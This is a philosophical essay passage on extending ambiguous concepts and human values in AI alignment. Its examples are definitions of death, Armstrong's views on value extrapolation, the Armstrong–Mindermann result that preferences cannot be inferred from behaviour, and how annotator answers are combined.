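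Some doctors and philosophers deny that this was a choice. They argue that an organism dies when it stops working as a whole, that the brain holds it together, and that medicine therefore discovered when death occurs. Critics answer that some brain-dead bodies on ventilators have survived for years, healed wounds and even grown, which makes it doubtful that biology settles the matter.

The law has not settled on one answer either. Under the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that American states began to adopt in the early 1980s, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped. British doctors use the loss of brain-stem function as their criterion. New Jersey makes an exception for people whose religion rejects brain death. In 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the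 brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she stayed on a ventilator until 2018 and received a second death certificate.

When a concept has splintered and someone has to act, declining to choose between definitions often has the same effect as choosing one. For example, a cautious rule might count people as dead only when every definition agrees. That rule would count every ventilated patient as alive, which is what supporters of the old definition wanted.

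### Armstrong on one heir or several

Armstrong told Filan that when a concept is extrapolated, there is sometimes "only one real inheritor of the old concept" and sometimes more. The pre-relativity concept of energy has one obvious successor. Temperature has at least two, because "it feels hot today" led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how people experience heat.

His favourite moral example is the statement that all men are created equal. Giving women the vote contradicted what its writers intended, but he sees it as a fairly direct extension of the statement. He doesn't think the modern concept of legal equality was already contained in earlier people's feelings about fairness. If people discarded that concept and started again from the same feelings, they might develop a different one.

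In *Go west, young man!*, Armstrong says that strong views on poorly defined concepts are "the general human state for preferences", and that people who hold them are often vague outside a few clear examples. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said his work aims to have an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values, rather than to align it with values that already exist in some idealised form.

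So he accepts the second and third premises for many of the values he cares about, but he disputes how much harm follows. His example is how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth. Most people have never worked this out, and several answers would fit everything they think. But hardly any of those answers lead to a world without art or without people. If every candidate is acceptable, an arbitrary choice among them may do little damage.

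This works for trade-offs between goods that everyone wants, but not for the patient on the ventilator, where the candidate answers differ as much as possible. Armstrong also suggests that society could avoid some hard cases by not creating them. For example, human rights would be much harder to define in a world with Neanderthals or highly intelligent chimpanzees, so people might decide not to create such a world. People couldn't avoid the ventilator case this way, because ventilators already existed when the question arose.

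### Undetermined and unreasoned

The fourth premise uses "arbitrary" both for choices that past use doesn't determine and for choices made without reasons. If Field is right about "mass", Newton's usage didn't determine the choice of rest mass, but physicists had good reasons for that choice. The objection requires that the choice be made without reasons, which doesn't follow from its being undetermined by past use.

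Physicists compared definitions of mass by what they wanted a theory to do, and they preferred rest mass partly because it made their theory simpler. Simplicity bias also makes a network favor simple hypotheses, so someone could object that the machine has reasons too. But the network in the digit experiment used the digit because it was easier to learn, and it would have been easier to learn even if the labels had been about vehicles. When a developer deliberately gives a network a bias because it suits the task, the reasons are the developer's.

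Having reasons for a choice is also a low standard. A shortage of organs is a reason to *want* ventilated patients to count as dead, but critics of the Harvard committee could fairly say it isn't evidence that the patients are dead. If the third premise holds, though, no such evidence exists, and the only reasons left are practical. People should then at least state those reasons openly, as the committee did.

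Reasons can also fail to settle which extension of a concept to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises representing human values as preferences with a single numerical score, partly because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that there is no common scale for comparing them. Two extensions might each preserve something important that the other loses. Even then, it may matter that a person makes the choice.

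One reason to ask humans, even if their choice is arbitrary, is that they may have the authority to make it. A newborn has no name until someone chooses one, and the parents may choose on a whim, but a stranger who registered a different name would still wrong them. Similarly, a developer who set a system's goal seems entitled to say how to extend it. But authority over one's own goals doesn't include authority over concepts that bind other people, such as death. A worker who labels 16 disputed cases has no more right than a neural network to decide when other people's relatives are dead.

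People can also be held accountable for their choices. We can ask a doctor or a legislator to explain a decision, dispute the explanation and remove them from their position. But a label of 0 or 1 contains no explanation, and the person who supplied it is often anonymous. A developer who documented the network's bias and defended it in public might be more accountable than one who collected a few labels. Asking people therefore adds accountability only if the developer records who answered and why.

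A third reply is that people can revise the answer later. States have changed their laws on death, and a developer can return to a rejected head. But a developer can also retrain a network, so a machine's choice is just as revisable in principle. Some decisions also can't be undone, since a new definition of death can't help a patient whose organs surgeons have already removed. And people who have lived with one extension of a concept for years may come to judge by it, so a later review may not be an independent check.

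Finally, people have preferences about their own preferences. Armstrong uses these meta-preferences to rule out bizarre extrapolations like the one tied to the blockchain. They can also settle some cases that seem open, because a person who learns that one answer conflicts with a standard they hold has a reason to choose the other.

But meta-preferences are made of concepts that can splinter too. Someone may want a simple moral system and also want to keep everything they now value, with no view about which matters more. Armstrong mentions two procedures. One extends ordinary values first and then fits them to the meta-preferences, and the other works in the opposite order. He doesn't know which is better. He also concedes that whether an extrapolation went "well" is a judgement based on our values, and that this judgement has to be extrapolated too.

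### Watching people instead of asking them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that we can't work out people's values from their actions without further assumptions, so observing what people do isn't enough to avoid these questions.

They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$ turns this into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. If $\pi$ is the person's policy, which specifies what they do in every situation, then

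$$p(R)=\pi.$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and has to recover both the planner $p$ and the reward function $R$. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce $\pi$ whatever the reward.

Consider a man who always takes cake when he could have fruit. At least three pairs explain this:

- He wants cake and is good at getting what he wants.
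- He wants fruit and reliably does the opposite of what would satisfy him.
- He wants nothing in particular and takes cake automatically.

Watching the person for longer won't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. This problem is worse than the one with the cow photographs, where labelling a single photograph from a desert would separate the hypotheses.

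Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two, although most people would find them far-fetched and expect it to. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program that produces the man's policy needs hardly any more code to produce the explanation "takes cake automatically". Adding two minus signs to a program for any pair $(p,R)$ turns it into a program for its opposite, $(-p,-R)$. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact reverse.

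The explanation we would accept is probably more complex than these, because it has to include details of human biases. In one study Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people's willingness to pay for goods changed with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, with mostly informal arguments. Their results also depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

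They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, and that these assumptions can't be derived from observation alone. People must already share many of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

This result counts both for and against the relocation objection. No amount of data about human behaviour would let a machine settle questions of value without human judgement. Someone has to supply normative assumptions, so the developer has no neutral method to use instead of asking people. But a person's answer is also behaviour, and interpreting it takes assumptions too. If a person labels a ventilated patient "dead", they may be expressing a considered view, making a mistake or repeating what they think the developer wants to hear. Treating the label as correct is one of these assumptions, and it is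 very safe when the question is whether an animal is a cow but much less safe when the question is whether a patient is dead.

### Choices made before anyone answers

The developer makes several decisions before a person sees a question, and each can affect the answer.

The first is which hypotheses to offer. Training produces only a few of the many that fit the data, and the network's inductive bias strongly influences which ones. If a system had learned only the heartbeat and whole-brain definitions of death, nobody could choose the one based on consciousness. Nor could they do as American lawmakers did and accept either of two criteria. A person in the disambiguate stage can only pick a head, not write a new hypothesis as a legislature can. So, contrary to the relocation objection, asking humans moves only part of the choice to them, and the rest stays with the machine.

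The hypotheses determine which cases people see, because active querying shows only those on which the hypotheses disagree. The heartbeat and whole-brain definitions of death agree that a patient in a permanent vegetative state is alive, so the program would never ask about such a patient, even though some people would consider this the most important case.

The order and wording of questions also affect people's answers. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes an American survey from around 1950, in which only 36% of people agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When the same question came after one about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. The question about American journalists seems to have reminded people of fairness between countries. It is hard to say which figure shows what Americans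 really thought, and a developer who asked only one version would not have known there was a problem.

People also differ from each other, and not only because some are careless. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski studied the kind of task used in MultiNLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreements often persisted when they collected more ratings and gave people more context. Adding labels reduces random error but won't remove a disagreement about what a word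 means.

Even when asking only one person, the developer has to decide which of that person's judgements count. The same post asks whether how we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers, "do you want it to?" It points out that people will probably make that decision while sober.

When people disagree, someone has to choose a way of combining their answers. One could add up everyone's preferences, weighted by how strongly they hold them. *Combining individual preference utility functions* raises the problem that many preferences are about how *other* people should live, such as a wish to spread one's religion. Adding up preferences doesn't settle the moral question of whether to count those ones.

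Majority voting has a different defect, in that it can produce a concept that none of the annotators had in mind. Suppose a third of the annotators think a mother is the woman who provided the egg, a third the woman who gave birth, and a third the woman who raised the child. If these are three different women, two thirds of the annotators reject each one, so the combined labels give the child no mother, although every annotator thought the child had one. Under the majority vote, a mother is "a woman with at least two of the three roles".

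A developer could avoid this by keeping the groups' answers separate and selecting a classifier for each group. Shapiro and Roberts describe people doing the same in ordinary language when they coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother", instead of deciding which woman to call the "mother". This works well for a medical form, which can have a box for each term, but not for a decision with only one outcome, such as whether to turn off a ventilator.
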